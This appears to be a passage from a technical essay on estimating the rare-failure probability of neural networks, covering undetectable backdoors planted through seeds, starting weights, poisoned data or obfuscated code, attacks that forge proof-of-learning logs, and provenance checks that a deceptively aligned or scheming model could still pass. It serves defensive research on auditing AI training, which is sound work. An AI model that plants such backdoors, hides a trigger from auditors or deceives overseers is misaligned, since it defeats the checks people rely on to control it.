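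This reply removes the need to choose, but only by requiring a complete explanation. ARC concedes that the agenda is now much more ambitious and that the difficulty has moved to its earlier steps. It argues that failure should at least be easier to recognise, because if ARC cannot explain a network whose inputs have a simple formal description, it can no longer attribute the failure to unexplained facts about the world.

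### "What SGD knows"

Matolcsi also objects that some probabilities can't be estimated reliably. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random English words and estimating the probability that it replies with at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". So many different replies could end that way that he considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible. He reports that ARC usually answers that the estimate doesn't have to be precise, only as good as what the model knows, or sometimes "what SGD knows".

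He sees two possible meanings of the phrase and thinks neither helps. It could refer to probabilities that training has built into the weights because they matter for performance. Matolcsi tried for a year at ARC to understand this idea and says he still can't explain what information SGD would have about the ending of that reply. The phrase could also refer to a belief that the model uses in planning, such as a scheming model's estimate of how often its cue to act will appear. That meaning is clear, but extracting the belief is ARC's older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to reveal information it has but might conceal. The model would use the belief at the particular moment when it makes its plan, so estimating averages over many inputs would not obviously help extract it.

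The train-and-explain statement avoids the phrase. It fixes the input distribution, limits the explaining algorithm to roughly the running time of training, and sets a numerical bound on the error. Researchers can test whether an estimator meets the bound without deciding what SGD "knows". This answers the objection for networks with formally specified inputs, though the bound only requires the estimator to do as well as a sampler.

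The same difficulty arises with real inputs. In another of Matolcsi's examples, a model fails when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 prompts out of 10,000. If they are independent, all three occur together with probability $8\times10^{-12}$. If they always occur together, the probability is $2\times10^{-4}$, 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on how people write prompts, and the network's weights may contain no information about that. ARC held that the estimator should use the correlation if the model represents it and need not do better otherwise. Matolcsi considers this reasonable but notes that such an estimate would often be of little use for predicting the frequency of ordinary failures.

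ARC now separates learning about the world from analysing the model. It accepts ordinary statistical evidence about the inputs but still insists on mechanistic analysis of the model, because gradient descent has heavily optimised the model to look good, whereas nature has not optimised the inputs to mislead anyone. A capacity problem remains, since somebody has to decide which facts about the data to learn. ARC proposes learning everything needed to predict the model's loss, because this should include anything training could have taught the model about its environment. It also prefers simple facts, so it accepts "Obama follows Barack" as a fact about the data but requires an explanation for "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model.

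The simplest illustration from the Alignment Research Center has a single input, drawn from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. The estimator infers the mean from samples and then calculates the model's average output mechanistically. For rare events, this can be much more accurate than counting failures in the samples. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model fails when the input exceeds 4, which happens about three times in 100,000. Ten thousand samples will probably include no failures, but they determine the mean to within about 0.01, which is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 4 per cent. This accuracy depends on the distribution being normal far beyond the range of the samples. If its tail is heavier, the estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude, even with a perfect explanation of the model.

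## When the seed, data or starting weights cannot be trusted

A transcript can reveal a hidden key that the training run generated, but not one that someone used beforehand to prepare an input to training and then withheld. The training algorithm can then run exactly as stated, with a complete transcript, and still produce a network containing a failure that no efficient estimator can detect. A dishonest supplier can plant such a failure through the seed, the starting weights, the data or the training program itself.

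### Tampered random bits

An attacker can compromise some simple networks by controlling only the seed. In the two white-box constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, for cosine units under a lattice assumption and for ReLU units under the planted clique assumption, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers that fill the hidden layer. In the cosine case, the attacker can then use a key to reverse the answer on any input that is not too close to the boundary between the two answers. This changes at most $d^{1/c}$ of the input's $d$ coordinates, where $c$ can be any whole number.

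The backdoor remains undetectable even if the attacker publishes the random bits, the training data and the finished classifier. This defeats estimators that use the transcript. Let $U$ be the honest, uniform distribution of seeds and $S'$ the attacker's distribution. An explaining algorithm $E$ and an estimator $G$ are both efficient, so running them in sequence is an efficient test of the seed. For any threshold $t$, therefore,

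$$\left|\Pr_{s\sim U}\left[G(T(s),E(s))\ge t\right]-\Pr_{s\sim S'}\left[G(T(s),E(s))\ge t\right]\right|\le\mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

The same inequality applied to estimators that see only the weights, and adding an explanation has not changed it. In the earlier example of a 40-bit secret, $E$ could read the secret from the seed. Here the attacker used the secret to choose the seed but did not write the secret into it.

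As before, the harm comes when the person with the key supplies some of the inputs. They can then reverse any answers they choose, while the estimator gives nearly the same figures for both families.

Once the attacker uses the key, anyone who sees one altered input beside the original can make the same alteration to other inputs. A developer could therefore learn the key from the first incident, but tail-risk estimates are meant to be available before then.

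### Public randomness

The remedy is to stop the developer from choosing the seed, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The person who checks the network can supply the random bits, the developer can prove that they sampled the bits correctly, or several servers can generate the bits together, if at least one of them is honest. In a simple joint scheme, each server commits to a random string before it sees any of the others. The servers then reveal their strings, and the developer combines them by writing a 1 in each position where an odd number of strings have a 1. The result is uniformly random if at least one server is honest and every server reveals the string it committed to.

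A seed from such a scheme has the distribution $U$, which the estimator's guarantee averages over. The attacker needed $S'$, so the attack no longer works, even if someone later solves the lattice problems.

The developer has to fix the training code and data before anyone draws the seed, or they could choose code or data to suit it. They also have to use the first seed drawn, because choosing among several weakens the guarantee, as does training 20 networks and choosing one to deploy. Large training runs sometimes crash and restart, so an auditor would need a record of every draw.

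Certified randomness works when a client specifies the training procedure and an outside firm only supplies computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder to protect a client who also relies on the firm's expertise. That client lets the firm decide how to train the network and has no standard procedure to hold the firm to.

### Starting weights that determine the result

A firm that designs the procedure also chooses the architecture and the starting weights. These choices can determine the result even if every later step is ordinary gradient descent.

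Goldwasser and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. For any network of threshold units, there is another that computes the same function, is larger by only a constant factor, and has zero gradient for every loss function. Gradient descent therefore leaves the second network unchanged. If its starting weights encode a hard 3-SAT formula or a check for a secret, its final weights do too, and they are still the output of gradient descent on the client's data.

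An auditor with the transcript would notice that the weights never moved. The construction in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) lacks this sign because its network does learn. Abbe and Sandon consider an unknown function $F$, drawn from some distribution, and a learner that sees random inputs labelled with the values of $F$. They prove that if some algorithm can predict $F$ on new inputs with accuracy $\alpha$, using polynomial time and polynomially many examples, then a network of polynomial size trained by SGD with one example per step can reach accuracy $\alpha-o(1)$. Here $o(1)$ is a shortfall that vanishes as the inputs get longer. The starting weights can be computed in polynomial time without knowing $F$.

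The proof uses an architecture and starting weights chosen to make SGD emulate the other algorithm. This works even with a small amount of noise in every weight update. One set of starting weights can also work for many learning problems. For any fixed polynomial limit on the number of examples and the time spent on each, it can make SGD emulate a general algorithm that learns everything learnable within that limit.

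SGD could emulate an algorithm that learns its task and also adds a hidden failure. This conclusion relies on the emulation in the proof, because the theorem itself guarantees only average accuracy, which a failure on one input in a billion would barely affect. If the conclusion is right, a guarantee for every network that gradient descent could produce, from any architecture and any starting weights, would have to cover nearly everything that an efficient algorithm could produce. It would then face the same barriers as a guarantee that covers all weights.

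Larger batches change the picture somewhat. Consider parity functions, which multiply together a secret subset of $n$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. An ordinary algorithm can find the subset from a modest number of examples by solving linear equations. Gradient descent on large batches has trouble because it averages over many examples, and the average contains almost no information about which subset is correct. Abbe and Sandon measure this with cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two functions drawn independently from the same distribution:

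$$\mathrm{CP}=\mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_x\,F(x)F'(x)\right)^2\right].$$

Two different parities are uncorrelated on random inputs, so for parities $\mathrm{CP}=2^{-n}$. For gradient descent with batches of $m$ examples and random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each weight at every step, they prove

$$\Pr[\text{correct}]\le\frac12+\frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac1m+\mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4}.$$

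Here $J$ is the sum of the sizes of the steps that training would take if the labels were random. When $\mathrm{CP}$ is tiny and $m$ is huge, the right-hand side is close to 1/2, and the network does no better than guessing.

This gives little reassurance about ordinary training. With a batch of a million examples, $m^{-1/4}$ is about 0.03, so the bound restricts accuracy only if $J/\sigma$ is below about 16. Developers usually add no noise to the weights, and without noise the bound does not apply. The bound also limits only what gradient descent can learn, so it does not rule out a failure that a designer puts into the starting weights before training.

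Requiring standard random starting weights is a more useful restriction, because Abbe and Sandon's universality result needs specially designed weights. A symmetry argument extends their negative result for parities to a typical fixed parity with random starting weights. They conjecture that training from random weights fails even without added noise when the target function has almost no correlation with a random network. If they are right, ordinary training probably cannot learn parities of many bits, and it may be unable to learn many cryptographic checks. A training-relative guarantee should therefore specify the architecture and the rule for drawing the starting weights, and the auditor has to trust that the developer used both.

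### Poisoned data

Even with a standard network and a public seed, somebody has to supply the training data. Developers take much of it from the public web, where an attacker can publish poisoned documents in the hope that a later model will train on them.

An attacker may need to poison only a small number of training documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data, which was about 260 billion tokens. Training on more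 than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect it.

Gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than a deliberate catastrophe, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They separately trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor. Later evidence suggests that such fading is not reliable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor from early training data could survive later training on clean data, that it worked more often in larger models, and that some effect remained when only 0.0005 per cent of the data was poisoned.

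In the experiment with 250 documents, the trigger phrase appears in the poisoned documents, so the transcript contains it. An explaining algorithm would have to notice about 420,000 suspicious tokens among 260 billion. That may be difficult, but no cryptographic assumption makes it infeasible.

In principle, a poisoner could keep the trigger for a failure out of the training transcript. Let $k$ be a secret string and $f$ a one-way function. Suppose the poisoned documents contain $f(k)$ and cause training to produce a network that fails only on inputs containing a string that $f$ maps to $f(k)$. The transcript then includes the documents and every change they made to the weights, but not $k$.

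Neither poisoning study tests whether documents can teach a network such a check, and there are reasons to doubt that they can. If Abbe and Sandon's conjecture is right, a network trained from random weights might not learn it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* also argues that a defender with suitable examples can reconstruct a poisoned trigger about as easily as the attacker installed it. But a guarantee that covers every possible dataset must cover any that could teach the check.

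### An explaining algorithm that nobody can write down

The train-and-explain statement appears to cover poisoned data, because a fixed dataset counts as part of the training algorithm. If $T_z$ is training on dataset $z$, the relevant part of the promise is

$$\forall z\;\;\exists\,E_z.$$

The explaining algorithm can therefore be different for each dataset. If a poisoner built the dataset from a secret $k$, $E_z$ could contain $k$ and copy it into the explanation. The statement would then be true for this dataset, even though only the poisoner could write $E_z$. The statement limits how long $E_z$ may run, but not how long it would take to find $E_z$.

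Hash functions have the same peculiarity. SHA-256 has more possible inputs than outputs, so at least two inputs share an output, and a short program that prints such a pair must exist, although nobody has found such a pair. When theorists define what it means for these pairs to be hard to find, they usually fix the attacker's program first and then draw the hash function at random from a large family. The program cannot contain the answer, because its author did not know which function would be drawn.

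The corresponding change here is to require one explaining algorithm for all data, which receives the dataset along with the seed:

$$\exists\,E\;\;\forall z,\qquad \pi=E(s,z).$$

This is close to ARC's informal picture of a process that runs alongside SGD and that a developer could write once and use on any dataset. ARC introduced the train-and-explain version because knowing that an explanation exists is of little use if nobody can find it. I think the same is true of the explaining algorithm.

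Requiring a single explaining algorithm brings the cryptographic barrier back. Let $f$ be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit secret $k$ to 256 bits. Suppose one poisoned dataset contains $f(k)$, another has a truly random 256-bit string in its place, and training installs the check in both cases. The first network fails whenever an input contains $k$, but the second almost certainly never fails, because a random string is an output of $f$ with probability at most $2^{-128}$. No efficient test can tell the two datasets apart, so a fixed pair of $E$ and $G$ gives almost the same estimates for both. The pair therefore cannot be accurate relative to $p$ on both, even with the complete transcript.

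This does not refute the matching sampling principle, because sampling still meets its error bound without any explanation. But if attackers can send messages to the model, a safety guarantee would need to be accurate on inputs from someone who knows $k$, and the barrier also affects accuracy on those inputs.

Short secrets protect the poisoner less well, because the explaining algorithm may run for about as long as training. If training takes $10^{24}$ operations and testing one candidate for $k$ takes 1,000, the explaining algorithm could test $10^{21}$ candidates, enough to cover every 69-bit string. A random 69-bit field would contain the trigger about once in $6\times10^{20}$ inputs. So if the explaining algorithm can recognise the suspicious value in the data and work out what to search for, it will find any trigger of this kind that is common enough to turn up by chance. The triggers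 it misses would matter only if someone who knew the secret sent them deliberately. Recognising the value may be the hard part, since a web-scale dataset contains many random-looking strings.

Another option is to average over datasets as well as seeds, with $z$ drawn from a known distribution of honestly collected data. Designing $E$ is then a well-defined task, but the guarantee gives almost no protection against poisoning. An average barely limits the error on a dataset that honest collection would hardly ever produce, such as one with documents that nobody would write by accident. Drawing the data publicly at random, as one can with the seed, does not solve this, because the poisoner may already have added documents to the collection being sampled.

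### Obfuscated training programs

The train-and-explain statement also covers unreadable training programs, such as a $T$ that a supplier delivers in scrambled form. An explaining algorithm exists that contains the original source code, including any secrets, but again only the supplier could write this algorithm.

If one explaining algorithm has to work for all programs, the transcript of an obfuscated program's run may help it no more than the finished weights would. Two programs can output the same weights $\theta$ without any input. Program A contains a seed and a dataset and uses them to train the network, while program B contains $\theta$ and prints it. If both are padded to the same size and put through indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, so the explaining algorithm must do almost equally well with either. Adding the transcript of the obfuscated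 program A does not help, because the explaining algorithm could have run the program and recorded every step itself.

Anyone who has the weights can write program B and scramble it in time polynomial in the size of program A. So whatever an efficient explaining algorithm can achieve with the scrambled training program, some efficient algorithm can achieve with the weights alone. The estimator is therefore still in the weights-only regime, even though it has a program that trained the network.

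Known methods of obfuscation are far too slow for training a large network, so this limits what theorists can prove but is not currently a practical threat. A developer can also avoid it easily by insisting on readable, standard training code. The guarantee then covers one public $T$ instead of every possible program, and researchers can try to write an explaining algorithm for that $T$. They can't make the data readable in the same way, because a value such as $f(k)$ looks random to everyone except the person who made it.

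### Waiting for the factors of RSA-2048

A hidden failure can defeat estimation even if nobody has tampered with the seed, starting weights, data or code. In Paul Christiano's example, a model fails only when it is given the prime factors of RSA-2048. The training transcript is complete, but it does not contain the factors because nobody involved in training knows them.

The factors of RSA-2048 exist, so an explaining algorithm that contains them also exists, but an explanation would not need them. The model can check two claimed factors by multiplying them and comparing the product with RSA-2048, and an explanation could describe this check in a few words.

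The difficulty is again the choice of $D$. Each of the two primes is 1,024 bits long. If $D$ fills a 1,024-bit field at random, the field contains one of them with probability $2^{-1023}$, or about $10^{-308}$. Training the model to lower this probability would not help. Matolcsi points out that such a small signal would be lost in the noise and probably leave the model's plan unchanged. If someone later factors the number and publishes the result, the model's inputs will no longer resemble $D$, and the estimate will no longer apply.

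ARC replies that the description of $D$ has to be flexible enough to include distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. Developers could then train the behaviour out of the model without being able to factor RSA-2048. One way to make this precise is with a condition $R$ that is easy to check but hard to satisfy, such as "the input contains two primes whose product is RSA-2048". The quantity to estimate becomes

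$$p_R=\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\,C(M(x))=1\;\middle|\;R(x)=1\,\right].$$

In this example, $p_R=1$. Sampling cannot estimate it, because nobody can produce an input that satisfies $R$. A mechanistic estimator might derive it from the network's structure, since the condition that triggers the catastrophe is the same as $R$. Understanding the structure would then make the estimate possible, rather than only reducing the computation it takes.

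The matching sampling principle does not usefully cover this case. Its inputs are random bits, so to represent realistic inputs, ARC would add to the network a generator that turns random bits into pictures or prompts. A generator for inputs that satisfy $R$ would have to factor RSA-2048. The principle allows the time of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, including the generator, which would be longer than anyone could wait.

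Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated estimation methods, but he thinks nobody has proposed a solution. I don't think ARC's remark about flexible distributions counts as one, because it gives a requirement for a solution but no method. Matolcsi also doubts that anyone could find the right distributions. Someone would have to describe a complicated distribution in which every input is realistic, and predict that the model will misbehave on it without being able to identify a single input where it does. The RSA example makes this look easier than it is, because the condition is already well known.

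The estimator might find candidate conditions by looking for checks inside the network and working out what the model would do if each one passed. But some checks can never pass, so what the model would do if they did does not matter. A check for the factors of RSA-2048 can pass, because RSA-2048 is known to have factors. For an arbitrary check, deciding whether any input passes is as hard as 3-SAT, and the transcript may not help.

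## Checking that the weights came from the stated run

An auditor who wants to rely on a guarantee about the networks that a training algorithm $T$ produces needs provenance, which means evidence that the weights really are the output of the stated run. Let $\eta$ be a dishonest developer's best chance of getting other weights accepted. If the seed is public and the developer has fixed the data in advance, the earlier Markov bound becomes

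$$\Pr\left[\text{the auditor accepts, and } |G-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\sqrt{kV}\,\right]\le\frac1k+\eta.$$

The first term covers honest runs and the second covers dishonest ones. With $k=100$, if a dishonest run passes the check one time in ten, the bound rises from 1 per cent to 11 per cent, and a better estimator cannot offset the increase.

### Running the training again

The simplest check is to get the code, data and seed from the developer, repeat the run and compare the weights. This takes as much computation as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

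The auditor's weights will also differ from the developer's, even if both are honest. Computers round after each addition, so a long sum depends on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, split each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently.

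These discrepancies are tiny, but every later update builds on them. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using the same starting weights and data order each time. The repeated weights differed from the originals by about 0.1 per cent of the distance between two independently trained networks after a single step, and by about 96 per cent after the whole run. Software settings that force a fixed order of operations reduced the whole-run figure to 57 per cent, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Comparing only the final weights is therefore a very weak test of whether the developer was honest.

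### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues keep errors from building up by checking short stretches of training. In their main scenario, a model's owner proves to a referee, such as a court, that they did the work of training it, so that a thief cannot claim the model. In another, a hired worker proves to the model's owner that they did their share of the training correctly.

The prover keeps a log containing the weights at regular intervals (checkpoints), the examples used in each step, a hash of those examples and the training settings. The verifier begins with a statistical test of whether the first checkpoint looks like random starting weights. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. The verifier then finds the largest changes between checkpoints in each pass through the data, repeats the training for those stretches and accepts results within a set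 tolerance of the logged weights. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because they expected a forged log to contain a big jump somewhere.

Their runs had 390 steps per pass. With a checkpoint every 12 steps and one check per pass, the verifier would repeat about 3 per cent of training, but the prover would have to store more than 30 times as many checkpoints as it would if it saved one per pass.

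Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log for stolen weights would take at least as much computation as training. Zhang and colleagues then published a method that needs less. The forger picks plausible starting weights, draws a straight line from them to the stolen weights, and places checkpoints along it with each gap smaller than the tolerance. The forger also alters the training examples until training on them barely changes the weights. When the verifier repeats a stretch of training, the weights therefore end up close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

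Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack works only with a looser tolerance than a careful verifier would allow. They then devised attacks that need less computation and work across different settings. They also showed that, because the verifier checks the largest changes, a forger can steer it towards stretches of training the forger has chosen. The tolerance has to allow for hardware noise, and nobody can model that noise precisely enough to set the tolerance optimally. Fang and colleagues concluded that provable security will require a better theory of how neural networks train. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making proof-of-learning withstand attack as an open problem.

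Proof-of-learning has two further weaknesses as support for a tail-risk guarantee. It aims to stop people who want to spend less than the cost of training, but a developer hiding a dangerous failure may be willing to pay for both a full training run and the tampering. Its tolerance also lets any sufficiently small change to the weights pass, and a small change can have a large effect on the tail. Suppose a network fails when an internal value with a standard normal distribution exceeds a threshold stored as a single weight. Lowering that weight from 6 to 5 makes failures about 290 times as common, from one in a billion to nearly three in ten million.

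### Which data the developer used

Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard, in which no feasible amount of computation should let a developer convince a verifier of a false account of the training data. The developer gives the verifier the full transcript and trusts them to keep it secret.

One of their tests relies on temporary memorisation. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has not seen. This advantage fades as training continues, so at each checkpoint it should be greatest for the most recent data. Invented checkpoints and checkpoints along a straight line between two real ones lack this pattern.

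They also derive the seed from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one bit of the data then changes both the starting weights and the order of the examples, so a developer cannot tailor examples to weights they already know. The developer may add a 32-bit number of their own to the hash so they can run several experiments, but this also lets them train several networks and keep the one they prefer.

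In experiments on GPT-2, an early language model, the tests detected missing data and a log stitched together from two runs. Undeclared additions are harder to find, because the verifier cannot test for memorisation of text they don't know about. Choi and colleagues added 5 per cent extra data, roughly 25 million tokens of program code, to one of 18 segments. The weights changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining that segment confirmed the discrepancy. The added code was nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the poisoning experiments described earlier. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests miss small additions and small direct edits to the weights, and that either could plant a backdoor. The tests do not cover reinforcement learning, because the developer does not know the training data in advance.

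### Reproducing the weights exactly

Comparing weights within a tolerance would be unnecessary if two honest runs gave identical results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieve identical results in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, where a client pays a company to train a model and can ask an independent auditor to repeat the run.

The company calculates each layer with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits, which removes most differences between GPUs. A difference remains only when a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and one GPU rounds up while another rounds down. The company records which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. In the experiments, the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, and the final weights matched exactly across three types of GPU.

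Because the weights match exactly, the two sides can compare short hashes of them. Each side builds a Merkle tree by hashing its checkpoints, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. If the final hashes differ, they work back down the tree to find where their runs first diverged. For a million checkpoints this takes about 20 comparisons, and a judge then repeats only one short stretch of training to decide who is at fault.

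This makes $\eta$ close to zero as long as at least one auditor is honest. A dishonest company could still misreport some rounding directions and so choose among slightly different networks. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not let the company plant a chosen backdoor, but leave a full analysis to future work. The auditor also has to repeat the entire run, and the method does not yet work for training distributed across many machines.

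### Replaying a random sample

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the auditor's work by running checks during training. Their system adds every update to a signed log, with hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. It also replays a random sample of updates (1 per cent in the experiments). Anyone with the starting weights can later check the log without repeating the training.

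The fingerprint comes from multiplying the weights by a fixed set of vectors. Altering the weights without changing the fingerprint requires altering many of them at once. Liu and Sharma tried to construct such alterations for a model with 100 million parameters, and the system detected all of them.

Unlike the memorisation tests, this system reliably detects undeclared data, but the experiments spread the false data evenly over the run. If $m$ updates are false, the replays miss all of them with probability $0.99^m$, which is 99 per cent for a single update, 37 per cent for 100 and 1 per cent for 459. A developer could therefore swap in a different network in one false update, and replay would usually miss it. Replaying more updates lowers $\eta$ but takes more computation.

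The fast version also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's machine and signs the log. Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot forge or modify this program. A cryptographic proof could replace the assumption but would be slower.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that training took place as stated, a developer first publishes commitments to the weights and the data, which are short strings that fix both without disclosing them. The developer then proves that running the stated algorithm on the committed data produces the committed weights. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, $\eta$ is negligible, and the auditor doesn't need to repeat the training or see the weights or data.

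The proof is hard to produce because the developer has to express the arithmetic of every training step as algebraic equations. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this is much harder for training than for a single use of the finished model. Training takes far more operations, often involves randomness, and carries its state from each step to the next.

Early work by Garg and colleagues covered logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature. Srivastava and colleagues report that proving one pass over 262,144 examples took at least 72 seconds and produced a 350-megabyte proof. A later system, Kaizen, handles a simplified image network with 10 million parameters. Srivastava and colleagues put its proving time at 22 minutes per training step, while *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 15. At those rates, proving 18,000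 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take six to nine months, even for a network less than a tenth the size of GPT-2. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system, zkDL, which takes less than a second per update at 10 million parameters, but they consider such proofs usually too slow to be practical. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic in their June 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

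Liang and colleagues handled models with 13 billion parameters by proving an easier claim. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some test sequences, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. The proof leaves out the training steps, so the computation it needs does not depend on how long training took. Although its name includes "proof of training", the method does not show that the weights came from the stated run. It also does not solve the sampling problem, because the score covers only the sequences the auditor chose.

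| Method | Who convinces whom | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | Model owner convinces a referee, or worker convinces the owner | ResNet-50, about 23 million parameters | Storage for checkpoints, plus retraining of selected stretches |
| Training-data tests (Choi and colleagues) | Developer convinces a trusted verifier who sees everything | Pythia, 1 billion | 1.3 per cent of training compute, plus any retraining |
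| Exact replication (Srivastava and colleagues) | Training company convinces a client, through an auditor | GPT-2, 117 million (fine-tuning) | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time for the company, 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor |
| Signed log with replay (Liu and Sharma) | Developer convinces anyone with the starting weights | 2.02 billion | Up to 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory |
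| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Kaizen) | Developer convinces an auditor without revealing weights or data | 10 million | 15 to 22 minutes per training step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | Developer convinces an auditor without revealing the weights | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |

For an estimator that uses the transcript, the auditor also needs evidence that somebody ran the explaining algorithm $E$ faithfully. In principle the same methods could provide it, with the auditor replaying some of $E$'s steps or the developer including them in a zero-knowledge proof. If $E$ takes as long as training, this would roughly double the work. None of the systems in the table checks a run of $E$.

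### Provenance and tail probability

Provenance establishes that $\theta=T(s)$, so nobody altered the weights during or after the run. It gives no estimate of the tail probability $p(\theta)$.

A correct provenance check must accept every honest run, even if the resulting network is dangerous. Liu and Sharma prove that their system has this property, called completeness. In the earlier example, where one seed in 1,000 produces a network with $p=10^{-6}$, every honestly trained network passes, so an accepted network still has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. A billion uses of a dangerous network would cause about 1,000 catastrophes.

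A deceptively aligned network could pass this check, because deceptive alignment could arise from ordinary training without tampering. A network trained on poisoned data would also pass if the developer declared that data as part of the run.

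## Giving the estimator a clean reference model

An auditor who cannot judge a suspect network $M$ by itself may still be able to compare it with a trusted reference model $R$. If the two differ only slightly, the estimator might need to analyse only the difference.

### The disagreement bound

Whenever $M$ fails on an input, either $R$ fails on it too, or the detector $C$ marks $M$'s output but not $R$'s. Writing $d$ for the probability of such a marked disagreement,

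$$p(M)\le p(R)+d,\qquad d=\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x))=1\text{ and }C(R(x))=0\right].$$

This holds for any two networks. If their outputs are random, as those of language models usually are, $x$ includes the random numbers, and both networks use the same ones. But if $R$ never fails, then $p(R)=0$ and $d$ equals $p(M)$, so the bound only restates the unknown quantity. The reference helps only if $d$ is easier to bound than $p(M)$.

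Counting disagreements between the two networks does not make the auditor's task easier. Suppose an auditor runs both networks on a million inputs and sees no marked disagreement. The 95 per cent upper bound on $d$ solves $(1-d)^{1{,}000{,}000}=0.05$, which gives about 3 in a million. Over a billion uses, that would allow 3,000 catastrophes. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the auditor would need about three billion inputs without a marked disagreement. Testing $M$ alone would take as many inputs and half the computation.

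However, a reference can help with false alarms. If $C$ wrongly marks one harmless output in 10,000, these false alarms will hide any rarer failure in a count of marked outputs from $M$. If $R$ produces the same harmless outputs, $C$ marks them for both networks, and they cancel in $d$.

The auditor could count every disagreement, whether or not $C$ marks it, which requires no detector but gives too loose a bound to be useful. The total rate $\Delta=\Pr[M(x)\neq R(x)]$ is at least $d$, but honestly trained networks disagree far too often for it to be a tight bound. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter language models trained from different seeds had scores up to 1.6 percentage points apart on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement. Two models that far apart must disagree on at least 1.6 per cent of the questions, or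 16,000 in a million. The real rate is probably higher, because models with equal scores can still miss different questions.

Direct counts of changed answers are no lower. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) compares classifiers trained on different samples of the same data. For BACE, a dataset of molecules, the rate of changed answers varied by 5.6 percentage points between test sets, so it must have been at least 5.6 per cent on one of them. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters had substantially different benchmark scores even when they were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

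Larger networks may agree more closely. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds were during training. The predictions diverged sharply and then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models, where they never did. Among the rest, larger models converged faster. Rare tokens converged less reliably than common ones, which is discouraging for estimating the probability of rare outputs. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $K$ guarantees only that the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, so $K$ would have to be as low as $2\times10^{-18}$ for this bound to guarantee agreement within one in a billion.

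### What a reference does to the cryptographic barrier

How much $R$ helps an auditor find a hidden failure depends on how $R$ is related to $M$. If $R$ is an exact rerun of the stated training, the two networks should be identical, and the auditor can find any altered weight by comparing them. Cryptography cannot hide the change, because the auditor does not have to interpret the weights. But if the weights match, the auditor learns only that $p(M)=p(R)$, and knows no more about the tail of $M$ than they already knew about the tail of $R$.

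Now suppose $R$ comes from an honest run of the training algorithm $T$ with a fresh seed. Let $A(M,R)$ be any efficient test that uses both networks. Anyone can run $T$, so there is also an efficient test that receives only $M$:

$$A'(M):\quad\text{draw a seed }s',\;\text{ compute }R=T(s'),\;\text{ return }A(M,R).$$

If no efficient test can tell clean networks from backdoored ones by their weights, then $A'$ cannot, and so neither can $A$. An independent reference may save the estimator a training run, but it does not weaken the cryptographic barrier.

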